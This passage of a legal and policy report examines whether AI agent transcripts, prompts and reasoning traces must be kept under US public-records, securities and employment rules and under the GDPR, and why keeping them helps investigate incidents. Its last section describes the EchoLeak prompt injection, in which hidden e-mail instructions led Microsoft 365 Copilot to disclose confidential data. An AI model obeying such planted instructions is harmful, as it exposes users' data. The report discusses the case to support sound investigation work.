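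Deleting drafts is also awkward. The law requires agencies to keep a draft as long as the report, but in Axon's evidence system a draft can expire only when the related footage does. Axon therefore advises agencies that keep reports longer than footage to keep every draft indefinitely.

A broad definition of "record" would probably not have saved these drafts. King County's schedule sets no required retention period for drafting and editing, and the Florida League would let a city delete a working draft when the final version comes out. Under either approach, a police department could accept that the draft was a public record and still let it be deleted once the officer signed the report. SB 524 preserves the drafts because it sets a retention period for a named document.

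### What the broad rule gains and what it costs

The best argument for Washington's broad rule is that an official who types a prompt at work usually knows then whether it is agency business. It is much harder to judge whether the AI's answer influenced a decision, and someone may have to do so months later, when admitting the influence would be embarrassing. The rule doesn't require that judgement to decide whether the material is a record. Leaving the chat on a vendor's server or using a private account doesn't change its status.

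It would also help with the audit trail in NARA's second scenario, which became a record only when security staff copied it for an investigation. In Washington the trail would be a record from the first day, and an agency would need a schedule that allowed it to delete the trail after 60 days.

The main difficulty is capturing the transcripts. Copying a chat by hand, as King County does, takes little time, but few employees are likely to do it reliably for hundreds of chats. Searching is also hard when nobody has labelled the material. When EFF asked police departments for reports written with Draft One, the Lafayette, Indiana, department said it had no way to list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 with a keyword search, because each report carried a disclosure.

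AI tools can create records that nobody wanted. Sarah Doar, a legal consultant who wrote MRSC's *PRA 2025*, joined a two-person Teams meeting and found an AI "Facilitator" transcribing it. She turned the feature off immediately, but it still sent both participants a partial transcript and a summary. Under the broad rule, someone had to decide what to do with the transcript and summary.

Most of these burdens come from asking busy people to do clerical work, so they matter less with an agent. The software that runs an agent can automatically save every step with a case number, so no one has to remember to file it, though the volume is still large.

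### Whether unread steps count

The benefits agent is a harder case because no employee typed or read anything in the renewal. The statutory definition depends on whether an *agency* made or received the material, and it expressly includes machine-readable material. It does not use the word "interaction", which comes from the State Archives' advice and suggests a conversation between a person and a machine.

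On that reading, the tool calls easily qualify as public records, because the agency's software sent the wage query to run a public programme and the agency received the answer. Oklahoma's *Use of AI Agents and Agentic Systems Standard* supports treating the agent's acts as the agency's own, since it makes agencies fully accountable for all their agents' actions and records. But a Washington court could ignore it because it is a governance standard from another state.

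Whether a reasoning trace is a public record depends on which copy is requested. A summary that reaches the agency fits the definition because the agency received it. The encrypted copy fits too, although nobody at the agency can read it. The full text on the provider's server is more doubtful. The Charlotte ruling relied on a contractual right to demand the data, and an agency whose provider never releases raw traces presumably has no such right. The broad rule probably doesn't cover the full text unless the agency negotiates that right.

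Washington judges have disagreed about how public records law treats machine-made material that no employee has looked at. The cases involve Flock cameras, which photograph passing cars and store the images for 30 days by default. Everett refused a request for half an hour of images because the city had never accessed them for an investigation. The Herald's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage is public record* (2026) reports that Judge Joseph Wilson ruled against the city, reasoning that it had chosen where to put the cameras and meant to conduct business there. A Skagit County judge had earlier gone further, holding that an agency need not possess a record for the disclosure law to apply, according to 404 Media's *Judge rules Flock surveillance images are public records*. Between those two rulings, a Pierce County judge ruled the opposite way, calling images that an agency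 had not retained "transitory" and exempt.

None of this is settled. The Skagit case went to appeal, Everett said it would appeal too, and rulings at this level bind only the parties. According to Stop Flock's *Sedro-Woolley, Stanwood still required to turn over Flock camera images*, the legislature has since exempted licence-plate data. That removes the immediate problem for cameras but doesn't answer the general question.

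Wilson's reasoning would fit the benefits agent well, because the agency chose the task, wrote the instructions and supplied the tools. The agent's steps are also a stronger case than the photographs, because every renewal ends in a decision about somebody's benefits, while most images of passing cars lead to no action. The Pierce County approach should worry the household, since it would exempt a trace because the agency had failed to retain it.

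If the steps are records, their retention period is fairly clear. Their function was to decide a household's eligibility, so an agency could hardly classify them as brainstorming. In Florida's scheme, the comparison of wages with the income limit would be a decision-supporting output and would be kept as long as the case. The League also recommends keeping fuller logs for longer when AI informs eligibility decisions. Australia expects the most from agencies when a system decides with minimal oversight. It says they should document how the system reached each decision and, if the technology limits what they can keep, reassess whether it is suitable. An agency that receives only an empty field in place of the trace would have to make that reassessment before using the agent.

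King County's method would fail here because there is no employee to copy the chat within 30 days. The agency would have to set up the agent's software to save each step to the case file as the agent works. Oklahoma's standard requires human approval before an agent affects eligibility for benefits or sends a letter on the state's behalf. Under that standard, a caseworker would have to approve the suspension, and it would be hard to argue that nobody used what the caseworker saw before approving it.

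## Regulated firms: which AI logs the record rules reach

Brokers and investment advisers had to keep their business messages long before people could send messages to AI models. NARA decides whether a transcript is a record by how it is used, and Washington State by whether it concerns public business. The main securities rule for brokers depends on whether something is a *communication*, which is hard to decide for a reasoning trace, though easy for an e-mail.

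Many firms will soon have to decide whether to keep their AI agent transcripts. *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) cites a June 2026 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, which found that 51% of banks were already piloting AI agents. BNY, a large American bank, has 134 "digital employees", each with a login, a nickname and a human manager.

### Three rules and a wave of fines

Rule 17a-4(b)(4), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under the Securities Exchange Act, requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep the communications they receive and copies of those they send, along with "any approvals thereof". The rule includes inter-office memoranda and covers only communications relating to the firm's "business as such".

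The SEC has never defined that phrase, which has been in the rule since 1961, according to the law firm Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. The closest it has come is a general statement in 2001 that a message's content and audience determine whether a firm must keep it, whatever the medium. Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* describes a case in which Arete Wealth Management argued in its defence that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague and that some of its employees' text messages had nothing to do with its securities business. A federal court in Illinois accepted neither argument in February 2026.

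Two other rules often come up in advice about AI logs:

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act Rule 17a-4(b)(4) | Broker-dealers | Communications relating to the firm's "business as such" | Three years |
| Advisers Act Rule 204-2 | Investment advisers registered with the SEC | Records of the advisory business, including written communications about advice, orders and clients' money | Five years |
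| FINRA Rule 4511 | Members of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator | Whatever FINRA's rules and the Exchange Act already require firms to keep | Six years, where FINRA's rules require a record and no other period applies |

Rule 4511 therefore can't turn an AI log into a record by itself. Some other rule has to cover the log first.

Firms read these rules cautiously, and are unlikely to risk becoming the test case for missing prompts, because of earlier penalties over text messages. From 2022 the SEC and FINRA penalised firms whose staff had discussed business "off-channel", meaning on personal phones and apps that the firm did not archive. SIFMA, the industry's main trade association, counts over 90 SEC cases and more than $2.2 billion in penalties in its letter to the SEC, *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025).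 Sidley gives over $1.1 billion for the SEC and FINRA together, but the SEC's first large batch of settlements, in September 2022, came to about that much on its own, so SIFMA's figure is probably closer to the total. SIFMA also complains that the SEC gave firms no credit for good-faith efforts to stop the practice.

### What FINRA wrote about logs, and what lawyers made of it

FINRA published its 2026 oversight report in December 2025. It describes the report as an "evolving resource or library of information" for its members, not a rule. The passages on logging are in a new chapter, *GenAI*, where FINRA first reminds firms that its existing rules, including those on record-keeping, apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

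The chapter's list of things that firms "may want to consider" includes monitoring prompts and responses, which "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting". The same item suggests tracking which model version the firm used and when. FINRA also warns that agents' multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. The questions it suggests firms may consider when developing agents include "how to track agent actions and decisions". The chapter does not classify any log as a record, cite Rule 17a-4 or Rule 4511, or give a retention period.

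Eight days after the report came out, the law firm Snell & Wilmer published a much stricter account of it. *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) says firms "must preserve the underlying telemetry", meaning the detailed log of how a system reached its result. It advises clients to log intermediate tool calls, data fetches and "decision pathways" and to treat those logs as records under Rule 17a-4. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* was milder but still described FINRA as urging firms to log prompts and outputs. RegTech Analyst's *FINRA warns firms on AI governance risks in 2026 report* repeated the view of Red Oak, a compliance vendor with an obvious interest in saying so, that firms are adopting AI faster than they build the record-keeping for it.

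FINRA's Rule 3110 gives the strict reading some support, because it requires a reasonably designed system of supervision, and a firm that cannot reconstruct what its agent did can hardly claim to supervise it. But this argument supports only a duty to have enough information to supervise. A firm might meet that duty by reviewing its agent's logs every week and deleting them after 90 days, whereas Rule 17a-4 would require it to keep them for three years. Snell & Wilmer's advice may be prudent, but the chapter does not impose the duty the law firm describes.

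In an example from Diamond and Sheridan, a compliance officer uses a personal ChatGPT account to write the firm's procedure for reviewing employees' own trades. The procedure lacks key elements, the officer keeps none of the exchange, and FINRA alleges failures to keep records and to supervise. The supervision charge could succeed even if the prompts did not count as records.

FINRA seems less certain than its interpreters. In January 2026 it was still inviting firms to describe how they were using agents (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026). Saurack noted in the summer that it had not started formal rulemaking on AI, although he expects rules eventually. FINRA has since issued its 2027 report, and Almazora writes in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026) that the regulator wants brokerages to tighten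 their controls on AI.

### Internet search or internal memo

Saurack sums up the legal disagreement as whether a prompt is more like an internet search or a message to a colleague. Firms would have no duty to keep it as a search, because regulators have not historically treated searches as records, but Rule 17a-4 would cover it as a message. According to Milbank's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the SEC's director of investment management has acknowledged confusion about which electronic communications firms must keep, and AI has made that confusion worse.

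Diamond and Sheridan set out arguments of very uneven quality on each side. The best argument against keeping prompts is that people communicate with people, whereas an employee who types a request into a chatbot is giving a command to software, much as she does when she uses a spreadsheet to calculate a total. A weaker argument is that the rule mentions inter-office memoranda because they are the only one-sided communications the SEC meant to include, so prompts must fall outside it. But the rule introduces memoranda with the word "including", which lawyers normally read as introducing an example rather than a complete list.

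The phrase "business as such" also probably doesn't exclude much. Diamond and Sheridan suggest that a prompt about compliance procedures might not concern the business of trading securities, but Arete made a similar argument about its compliance texts and lost.

One argument on the other side is that a prompt is an indirect communication with the AI company's employees, who may review it. That argument is too broad because it would also cover search queries, since search engine companies have employees and store what people type. Another argument is that FINRA already holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI wrote them. That is true, but FINRA was answering questions about material that firms distribute to investors, so its answer doesn't help with a prompt that never leaves the office.

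The argument from the rule's purpose is better. Examiners use records to find out what a firm intended and how carefully it checked, and a chat in which an employee works out a policy with an AI is good evidence of both. If firms can delete such chats, staff can hide shortcuts by taking them in a chatbot instead of in an e-mail. But the rule has never covered everything an examiner would find useful. SIFMA points out that the original rules deliberately left out spoken conversations, where staff must also have taken many shortcuts.

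### A recommendation and a data search

Both comparisons assume a person at the keyboard. Suppose instead that a brokerage runs two agents. One reviews portfolios and advises a client by e-mail to sell a bond fund. The other collects prices and company filings each morning and stores them in a database for the firm's analysts.

The e-mail to the client is a record under any of these comparisons, because the firm sent it and it is about securities. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*, explains that even a chatbot's outputs may count as correspondence or retail communications, depending on who receives them, and that firms must then review and retain them. Rule 17a-4 also covers approvals, so if a supervisor clears the e-mail before it goes out, the firm must keep the approval too. It is less clear whether an automatic check by another AI model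 is an "approval", but a firm that used such a check in place of a supervisor would have trouble arguing that it wasn't.

Whether the firm must keep the prompt and the reasoning trace behind the e-mail depends on which comparison is used. If they are like the searches an adviser runs before writing to a client, the firm may delete them. If they are like internal communications, the trace resembles an analyst's memo on why the client should sell, and the firm must keep it for three years.

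The memo comparison is convincing when somebody receives the reasoning, such as an adviser who reads a summary of it before sending the e-mail. It is much weaker when the agent sends the e-mail alone, because nobody reads the trace and the SEC's 2001 statement made a message's audience part of the test. As a result, the firm perversely has to keep reasoning that a person checked but has a decent argument for deleting reasoning that nobody checked. Rule 204-2 doesn't obviously fix this for investment advisers, because although it reaches communications about advice that an adviser only *proposes* to give, they still have to be communications.

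Firms may weaken the search comparison by making their agents more like staff. If one of BNY's digital employees sent its manager a message about the bond fund, it would be strange to call the message a search, because it would have a sender with a login and a recipient with a job title.

The data-gathering agent is an easier case because its queries are more or less searches. They fall outside Rule 17a-4(b)(4) because they are not communications in any ordinary sense, and a human analyst who downloaded the same prices would not create a communication that the rule covers either. The phrase "business as such" does not exclude the queries, since market data is plainly part of a brokerage's business. If the agent also writes a morning note and sends it to the analysts, the note is an inter-office memorandum in every respect except that an agent wrote it, and the firm should keep it.

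The other agent may also rely on data that the data-gathering agent stores. If a stored price is wrong, the query log may be the only evidence of why the client got bad advice. That is a good reason to keep the log, but it doesn't make the log a communication.

A firm that decides its traces are records must also decide where to store them. Rule 17a-4(i) requires an outside company that stores a broker's records to file an undertaking with the SEC, promising the commission access to them. SIFMA reports that some cloud providers refuse. The firm therefore can't assume that leaving its records on an AI provider's servers satisfies the rule.

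### The industry's case for narrower rules

In October 2025, SIFMA asked the SEC to exclude AI material from the rule altogether, including AI-generated meeting summaries and "any inputs into and outputs from any artificial intelligence platforms or tools". Firms would keep only communications with clients and other outsiders that concern investment advice or transactions in substance. The proposal would also delete the phrase "business as such" from the rule, apply a single three-year period to brokers and advisers, and give firms with reasonable policies a safe harbour if they missed something.

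SIFMA argues that the rules were written with formal letters in mind, but now require firms to archive all the short messages people send where they would once have made a phone call. It followed up in May 2026 with *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements*, in which large firms reported keeping 28 million communications on one typical weekday. Storage cost broker-dealers between $80,000 and about $37 million a year each, and 44% of firms had not permanently deleted messages they had decided they didn't need to keep, even where they had a policy for destroying documents.

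SIFMA calls the surveys "small" and "informal" and gives the range of firms that answered but not the number, so 44% could be only a few firms. The firms also have an interest in the outcome. SIFMA's claim that large firms may be keeping over a trillion communications a year can't be right. At 28 million a day, the total over 250 working days is 7 billion, so the claim is more than a hundred times too high. If the firm with the largest storage bill also had the most messages, it paid about half a cent per message.

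The surveys' main limitation is that they measured ordinary communications, not AI logs. They are decent evidence that fear of enforcement makes firms keep things they don't need, but they can't show what it would cost to keep agents' transcripts, which might be far bulkier than e-mail.

The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents investment funds, has made a similar case about Rule 204-2. *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) quotes the current SEC's view that the off-channel cases "identified no direct investor harm". ICI adds that large archives are a privacy and security risk to investors.

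### The case for keeping the rules broad

Diamond and Sheridan's argument from purpose is also the main investor-protection argument against SIFMA's proposal. Suppose the client in the example sells her bond fund, loses money and complains. The reason given in the e-mail is that interest rates were about to rise, but the trace shows that the agent had mixed up her retirement date with another client's. If the firm deleted the trace the same evening, neither FINRA nor the firm's supervisors could find the mistake or check whether other clients received advice based on it.

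The lack of proven harm in the off-channel cases is weaker evidence than it seems, since a regulator can't find harm in messages that no longer exist. Still, it suggests that the SEC fined firms very heavily for missing material that nobody could show was important. A fair reading is that the penalties were too large, but that doesn't mean the rule covers too much.

SIFMA's justification for its AI exclusion does not fit agents that e-mail clients. SIFMA argues that AI inputs and outputs are not communications between natural persons and do not go to customers. That describes an employee using a chatbot quite well, but an agent's e-mails to clients do go to customers. Taken literally, the exclusion would remove the e-mail about the bond fund from the rule, even though SIFMA says firms should keep this kind of client-facing advice. SIFMA may not have intended this. It proposes to leave firms'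 supervisory duties unchanged and notes that they could keep more than the rule requires, but a firm that expects a complaint has little reason to keep extra records.

A narrower exclusion would address most of SIFMA's concerns about volume. The SEC could exempt searches, drafting help and data gathering, but require firms to keep any logs they have of the run behind a recommendation for as long as they keep the recommendation. Until then, Saurack's advice to treat AI interactions tied to customer information as records by default seems about right. He presents it as a precaution while the question remains open. A lawsuit could require a firm to preserve the same logs whatever the SEC decides.

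### The SEC's proposals are late

The SEC's regulatory agenda, published in July 2026, lists amendments to Rule 204-2 and Rule 17a-4(b)(4). The commission has labelled both amendments "deregulatory", which Sidley takes as a sign that it intends to narrow the rules. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the two proposals were due in October and that one is meant to clarify or remove the phrase "business as such".

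Neither had appeared by mid-November. On 18 November, the SEC's rulemaking index included proposals from the same agenda on custody, proxy voting, political contributions and executive pay, but none on record-keeping. Its *Press Releases* page listed none either. The commission may still act on the idea, since agenda dates are only estimates, but it has no obligation to act on what it lists.

For now, the 1961 wording stands. Diamond and Sheridan think the current SEC is unlikely to seek large fines from firms that don't treat AI use as creating records, but a later administration could interpret the wording differently.

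### California names the data

California's employment rules apply whether or not a record counts as a communication. Under regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, employers must keep "automated-decision system data" for four years from the date of the record or of the personnel decision, whichever is later. The term covers data that goes into such a system, data that comes out of it, and data used to customise it for a particular employer.

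Suppose the brokerage is in California and uses a third agent to rank job applicants. The brokerage must keep the CVs the agent read, the scores it gave and, on a natural reading, any reasoning trace the firm received, even if the agent never sent anyone a message. It would have a clearer duty to keep the reasoning behind a rejected job application than the reasoning behind its advice to sell a bond fund. In this respect, the California rule is closer to the logging requirements in the European Union's AI Act than to Rule 17a-4. But the California rule applies to records that an employer creates or receives, so it probably doesn't help an applicant if the AI provider never released the trace.

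## The case for deleting transcripts early

People who want AI transcripts deleted early mostly argue from data-protection law, which sets a maximum retention period. Record-keeping rules set only minimum periods, so an organisation that kept every transcript forever would rarely break them. The argument for early deletion is mostly made on behalf of the people described in the transcripts, many of whom never dealt with the agent.

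### What a transcript collects

*Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes agents that routinely combine customer records, transaction logs, session history and directory data. Each of these sources may have its own access rules and deletion dates. Once an agent has read from all of them, anyone who can open the transcript can see the results in one place.

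Some of this data is there only because of how the agent did its task. Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, gives an example in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). To check whether an employee is invited to an event, an agent could download the whole guest list, with the data of everyone on it, or ask the organiser about that one employee. The same can happen in the benefits renewal. The application may name children, a landlord and a former partner who pays maintenance, and a loose search of the wage database may return the earnings of a stranger with a similar name.

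The AEPD is particularly worried about organisations that use one model for several unrelated jobs. If a city runs benefits renewals, parking fines and job applications through the same model, the model's log brings together information about anyone who appears in more than one of them. This makes profiling easier and a breach more harmful, especially when an outside company runs the model. Breaches are common enough to plan for. By the AEPD's count, organisations notified people in Spain of breaches of their data more than 200 million times in 2025, about four times per person, though that figure covers all kinds of systems and probably few of the cases involved agents' logs.

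Someone with proper access can also reuse a log for another purpose, such as adjusting a model. Contracts can reduce this risk. For example, since March 2023 OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. Contracts offer less protection against court orders, and a court has already ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that its users had deleted.

Employees appear in transcripts too. The AEPD warns that logs about an agent's users can turn into "hyper-surveillance" and that an employer could use them to profile its staff's behaviour. A caseworker who knows that managers can read every question may stop asking awkward ones, such as whether the office has been applying a rule wrongly for years. This chilling effect is plausible, but the AEPD doesn't measure it and also lists deterring abuse as a benefit of logs. Both effects occur because staff know that somebody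 may read the log, so an agency can't easily have one without the other.

The argument that keeping transcripts chills employees is weak for the renewal, because no employee typed anything. It is stronger if a caseworker questions the agent before approving a suspension. Even then, the agency could replace users' names in the log with codes, as the AEPD suggests, which would make casual monitoring harder while keeping the record of what the agent did.

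### Storage limitation and the right to erasure

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out the main principles (European Union, 2016). *Data minimisation* requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. *Storage limitation* allows data to stay identifiable only as long as that purpose requires. Neither principle sets a number of days, but Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, calls for the storage period to be "limited to a strict minimum" in its *Principles of Data Protection*.

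Article 5 also requires the organisation to be able to show that it complies. A benefits office that still has a transcript after five years must therefore be able to explain why it needs the transcript, and the people in it don't have to prove that keeping it harmed them.

Public bodies have fewer ways to justify keeping transcripts than companies do. A company can often rely on its "legitimate interests", but a public authority can't do so when it performs its official tasks. It will usually need a legal duty or a public task as its basis, and the law that creates either one may set storage periods. If a national statute required the office to keep the evidence for each suspension for three years, that would largely settle how long to keep the evidence, but not how long to keep the record of the rest of the run.

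The right to erasure is in Article 17 of the same law, which lawyers cite as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). People can have their data erased if the organisation no longer needs it for its original purpose, if it handled the data unlawfully, or on a few other grounds. Four of the exceptions matter for public records. Applied to a European office running the same renewal, they would probably work like this:

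| Exception | What the office could keep | What it would struggle to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | The wage figure, the suspension command and the letter, if a statute requires a case file | The AI provider's copies of the same material |
| Public task | Whatever the office needs to run and check the programme | A whole downloaded list when it needed one entry |
| Archiving in the public interest | Cases of lasting value, if erasing them would seriously impair the archive | Every routine renewal |
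| Legal claims | The run behind a decision that someone disputes or still could | Runs that nobody can challenge any longer |

All four exceptions apply only "to the extent that processing is necessary", where *processing* means any handling of personal data, including storage. They therefore protect public records without allowing the office to keep everything. The office has to connect each part of the transcript to a duty, a task or a claim, and a good reason for keeping the wage figure doesn't justify keeping forty other entries that the search returned. The exceptions also apply only to a person's request for erasure. The office must still comply with storage limitation when nobody has made a request.

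Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* notes that keeping lots of data "just in case" can conflict with the GDPR's principles. This weakens any argument that every detail is "necessary" because it might matter to some future inquiry. The archiving exception allows more precaution. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)* explains that an archive may store data for uses it hasn't specified yet, but must check each time it uses the data whether anonymised data would do.

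### What the authorities advise about logs

Data-protection authorities have begun to apply these principles to agents. Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists four papers on the subject, published from November 2025 to March 2026 by the Turkish, British, Spanish and EU authorities.

The Spanish guidance recommends a "no log" policy for components that several tasks share, such as the language model. The model's log would record where a request came from and what type it was, but not its content. The content could still go into a separate log for each task, under the organisation's own rules and with strict deletion dates for each category of data. Elsewhere in the guidance, the AEPD asks for records of the information that all reasoning processes handle, the sources the agent consulted, and what went into and came out of each service.

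Taken together, this advice is to store the content once, in a place with one purpose and a known deletion date. It does not support an agency storing nothing. For the renewal, the model provider would keep almost nothing, and the benefits office would keep a log tied to the case.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions under a law parallel to the GDPR, takes a similar position. The EDPS (2025) wants processing to be traceable and auditable, but it also applies data minimisation to the entire life of an AI system. It says that people's rights, including access and erasure, apply to the prompts and outputs of generative AI as well as its training data. An institution therefore needs to be able to find one person's data in its logs. But the EDPS adds that an institution doesn't have to store extra information solely to handle access or erasure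 requests, so the possibility of such a request is a poor reason to keep a transcript.

### What providers delete

OpenAI's 30-day default fits this advice fairly well. As of June 2026, its abuse-monitoring logs could also include the labels that its automatic classifiers attach to prompts and responses. OpenAI may keep the logs longer if it needs them to protect against harm, so the logs of a run that looks dangerous may be kept for more than 30 days.

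Zero data retention goes further, but OpenAI acknowledged a drawback in August 2026. The safety checks that work with zero retention look at each exchange separately, but some serious risks in long tasks may be visible only across several exchanges. People who investigate AI incidents make much the same argument for keeping transcripts.

OpenAI's proposed Private Safety Processing would look for patterns across related exchanges without giving OpenAI the content. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* reports that the content would stay on the customer's own systems or under encryption keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI would get only limited safety signals. If it works, it weakens the argument that the provider must keep a readable copy for safety. It would also make a benefits office's own log more important, because if the office saved nothing, there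 might be no readable transcript anywhere.

Advice to businesses allows more time. *Creating a data retention policy for personal information and AI* (2026), slides for a June webinar by the records consultancy Contoural, suggests keeping AI prompts for 90 days and moving anything that counts as a record into a proper filing system. Contoural also warns that aggressive deletion leads to "underground archiving", in which employees who expect to lose material save it on USB sticks, home computers and personal e-mail. It gives no figures, but if this happens even occasionally, early deletion replaces one controlled copy with several that nobody tracks.

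Some agents have a version of this problem too, because they carry facts from one run to the next in what the AEPD calls long-term memory. If the renewal agent saved a note in March accusing a household of hiding earnings, deleting the March transcript would leave the note in place and might remove the evidence for it.

### Why removing names is not enough

An agency might try to avoid these problems by removing names and keeping the rest. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested how well that protects people. They used patient profiles from MedQA, a set of questions based on the US medical licensing exam, and real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection. After cleaning each set in various ways, they simulated someone who knows three facts about a person and wants to find out more.

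The researchers drew the three facts at random from the person's original record and reworded them so that simple text matching would not work. A search model then looked for the cleaned record that best fitted the facts. A language model compared that record with the original, claim by claim, to estimate how much of the original information remained.

| Treatment | Correct match, medical | Correct match, chats | Information left, medical | Information left, chats |
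|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97% | 85% | 85% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal identifiers | 79% | 82% | 74% | 74% |
| Repeated rewriting by GPT-4o to hide traits such as age, job and location | 54% | 65% | 47% | 54% |

The commercial tool lowered the score by only about 11 percentage points, from 85% for untreated text (first row) to 74%. Untreated text presumably scored below 100% because the matching and scoring are imperfect. The tool removed names, addresses and dates, but it left enough medical and social history to identify people.

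The medical result probably overstates the tool's weakness, since profiles written for exam questions are unlikely to contain many names. But the tool did no better on the real chats. A more important limit is that the simulated attacker knew three true facts about someone whose record was definitely in the data. A stranger browsing a leaked file would find it harder to identify anyone, but a former partner or neighbour might not, because they could easily know that someone lost a job in spring, has three children and recently moved. In a benefits case, these may also be the people a claimant most wants to keep from seeing the file.

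Xin and colleagues also tested synthetic records. They trained a small language model on the private profiles and had it write new ones, adding noise during training to limit the influence of any one person (a technique called differential privacy). This protected people much better, with only about 10% of the medical information left even at the weakest privacy setting they tested. But the new profiles were nearly useless for answering the exam questions. A model scored 42% with them, compared with 69% with the originals and 44% with no profile. Better techniques may improve on this, but a synthetic record could never show what an agent did to one household.

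An agency that removes names from its transcripts and keeps them indefinitely should assume that the transcripts still contain personal data and are therefore still subject to storage limitation.

### What the household would lose after 30 days

Suppose the agent searched the wage database too loosely, found a cousin's earnings and suspended the household's benefits on 1 March. If the provider deletes its copy on 31 March but the office keeps a full log, the household loses very little, because it would still have the query, the answer and any summary of the reasoning that the office received.

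If the office deletes its log on the same day, the case file might contain only the wage figure and the letter. These show that the agent found earnings, but not which name or number it searched for. The household can say the money isn't theirs but can't show how the mistake happened, and other households with the same problem would have to discover it for themselves.

Under the GDPR, an organisation has a month to act on a person's request for their data and can extend that by two months for complex cases. A household that asked promptly, on 2 March, could still get its answer after the log was deleted, unless the office took the log out of the deletion queue when the request arrived.

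The cousin also has an interest in what the office keeps. The cousin's earnings belong in the household's file less than any other data there, but they are also the best evidence of the error. The office can't fully satisfy both the household and the cousin while the decision is open to challenge. It seems fairer to keep the evidence until the time for a challenge has passed, because the household has lost its income and the cousin faces only a risk. After that, the office has little reason to keep the cousin's wage data and could remove it without deleting the whole run.

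A thirty-day limit is therefore sensible for a provider's duplicate but far too short for the office's own log. Most of the privacy case still holds, since its best arguments are about spare copies, shared logs and data the agent never needed.

### Privacy as a reason to avoid scrutiny

Deleting a transcript protects the people in it, but it also protects the agency that made the decision. Critics can reasonably suspect that an agency citing privacy mainly wants to protect itself. Axon's product manager, for example, cited problems with disclosure, not privacy, as the reason for discarding drafts of police reports.

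Supporters of early deletion reply that if an office deletes every log after the same number of days, no official can pick out an embarrassing one. In *Ephemerality And Managing Records In The Age Of AI* (2026), Ramsden, a lawyer at Jones Walker, argues that not keeping material may be correct under an established programme. Ramsden sees the failure as being unable to explain whether the organisation excluded the material deliberately, deleted it on schedule, couldn't get it from a vendor or lost it despite a duty to preserve it. European law makes a deletion schedule easier to check, because organisations must generally tell people how long they will store their data, or how they will decide.

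This reply answers the concern about selective deletion, but somebody still has to choose the retention period. If households have 90 days to appeal and the office deletes its logs after 30, the same rule applies to every household, but those that appeal after day 30 can't use the logs as evidence. An official who wanted to avoid scrutiny would find such a schedule more useful than destroying records case by case, because nobody would have to make a suspicious decision about a single case.

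A simple way to check a retention period is to compare it with the time people have to complain. In this example, an agency that keeps its log for 120 days gets most of the privacy benefit and can't easily use the schedule to escape appeals. Having someone outside the agency approve the period also helps. The National Archives does this for US federal records, but an agency that classifies its transcripts as non-records can choose a period without outside approval.

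A retention period based on appeals would still be too short for errors that only an audit can find, such as a loose search that affects one renewal in five hundred.

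## The case for keeping transcripts so that incidents can be investigated

An auditor who finds that one renewal in five hundred used the wrong person's wages still has to work out why. The agent's instructions may have been too loose, the wage database may have returned a bad match, or the agent may have seen two different names and treated them as the same person. Each cause needs a different fix, and the letter to the household doesn't show which one occurred.

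### What an investigator looks for

Ezell and colleagues borrow their method from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the immediate mistake back to the supervision and organisation behind it. They divide the causes of an agent's harmful act into three kinds. *System factors* exist before the run and include the model's training, its standing instructions and the scaffolding code around it. *Contextual factors* belong to the particular task, such as a vague request, an unavailable tool or a document containing false information. *Cognitive errors* happen during the run, when the agent overlooks information, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a sound choice incorrectly. They use "cognitive" as a label for visible failures, without assuming that agents think as people do.

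| Kind of cause | How it might arise in the renewal | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The standing instructions tell the agent to accept approximate name matches | The instructions, the scaffolding's logs and the history of changes to both |
| Contextual factor | The wage database returns a cousin's earnings | The prompt, the query, the answer and any error messages |
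| Cognitive error | The answer gives the cousin's full name, but the agent attributes the earnings to the claimant | The reasoning trace, the tool calls and their times |

All three could be true of the same run. If the agency only told the agent to read names more carefully, the agent would still have the loose instructions when it handled the next household.

Ezell and colleagues also match each kind of log entry to the causes it can help identify. User prompts and retrieved documents help identify only contextual causes. Reasoning traces help with all three kinds of cause, but so do the agent's responses, its actions, and basic metadata such as timestamps. The matching therefore doesn't show that an investigator who has the actions also needs the reasoning trace.

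The paper's case study is a better argument for keeping the trace. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public accounts are consistent with two explanations. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Its actions would look the same in both cases, but the first suggests a problem with how the software labels its inputs and the second a problem with the model itself.

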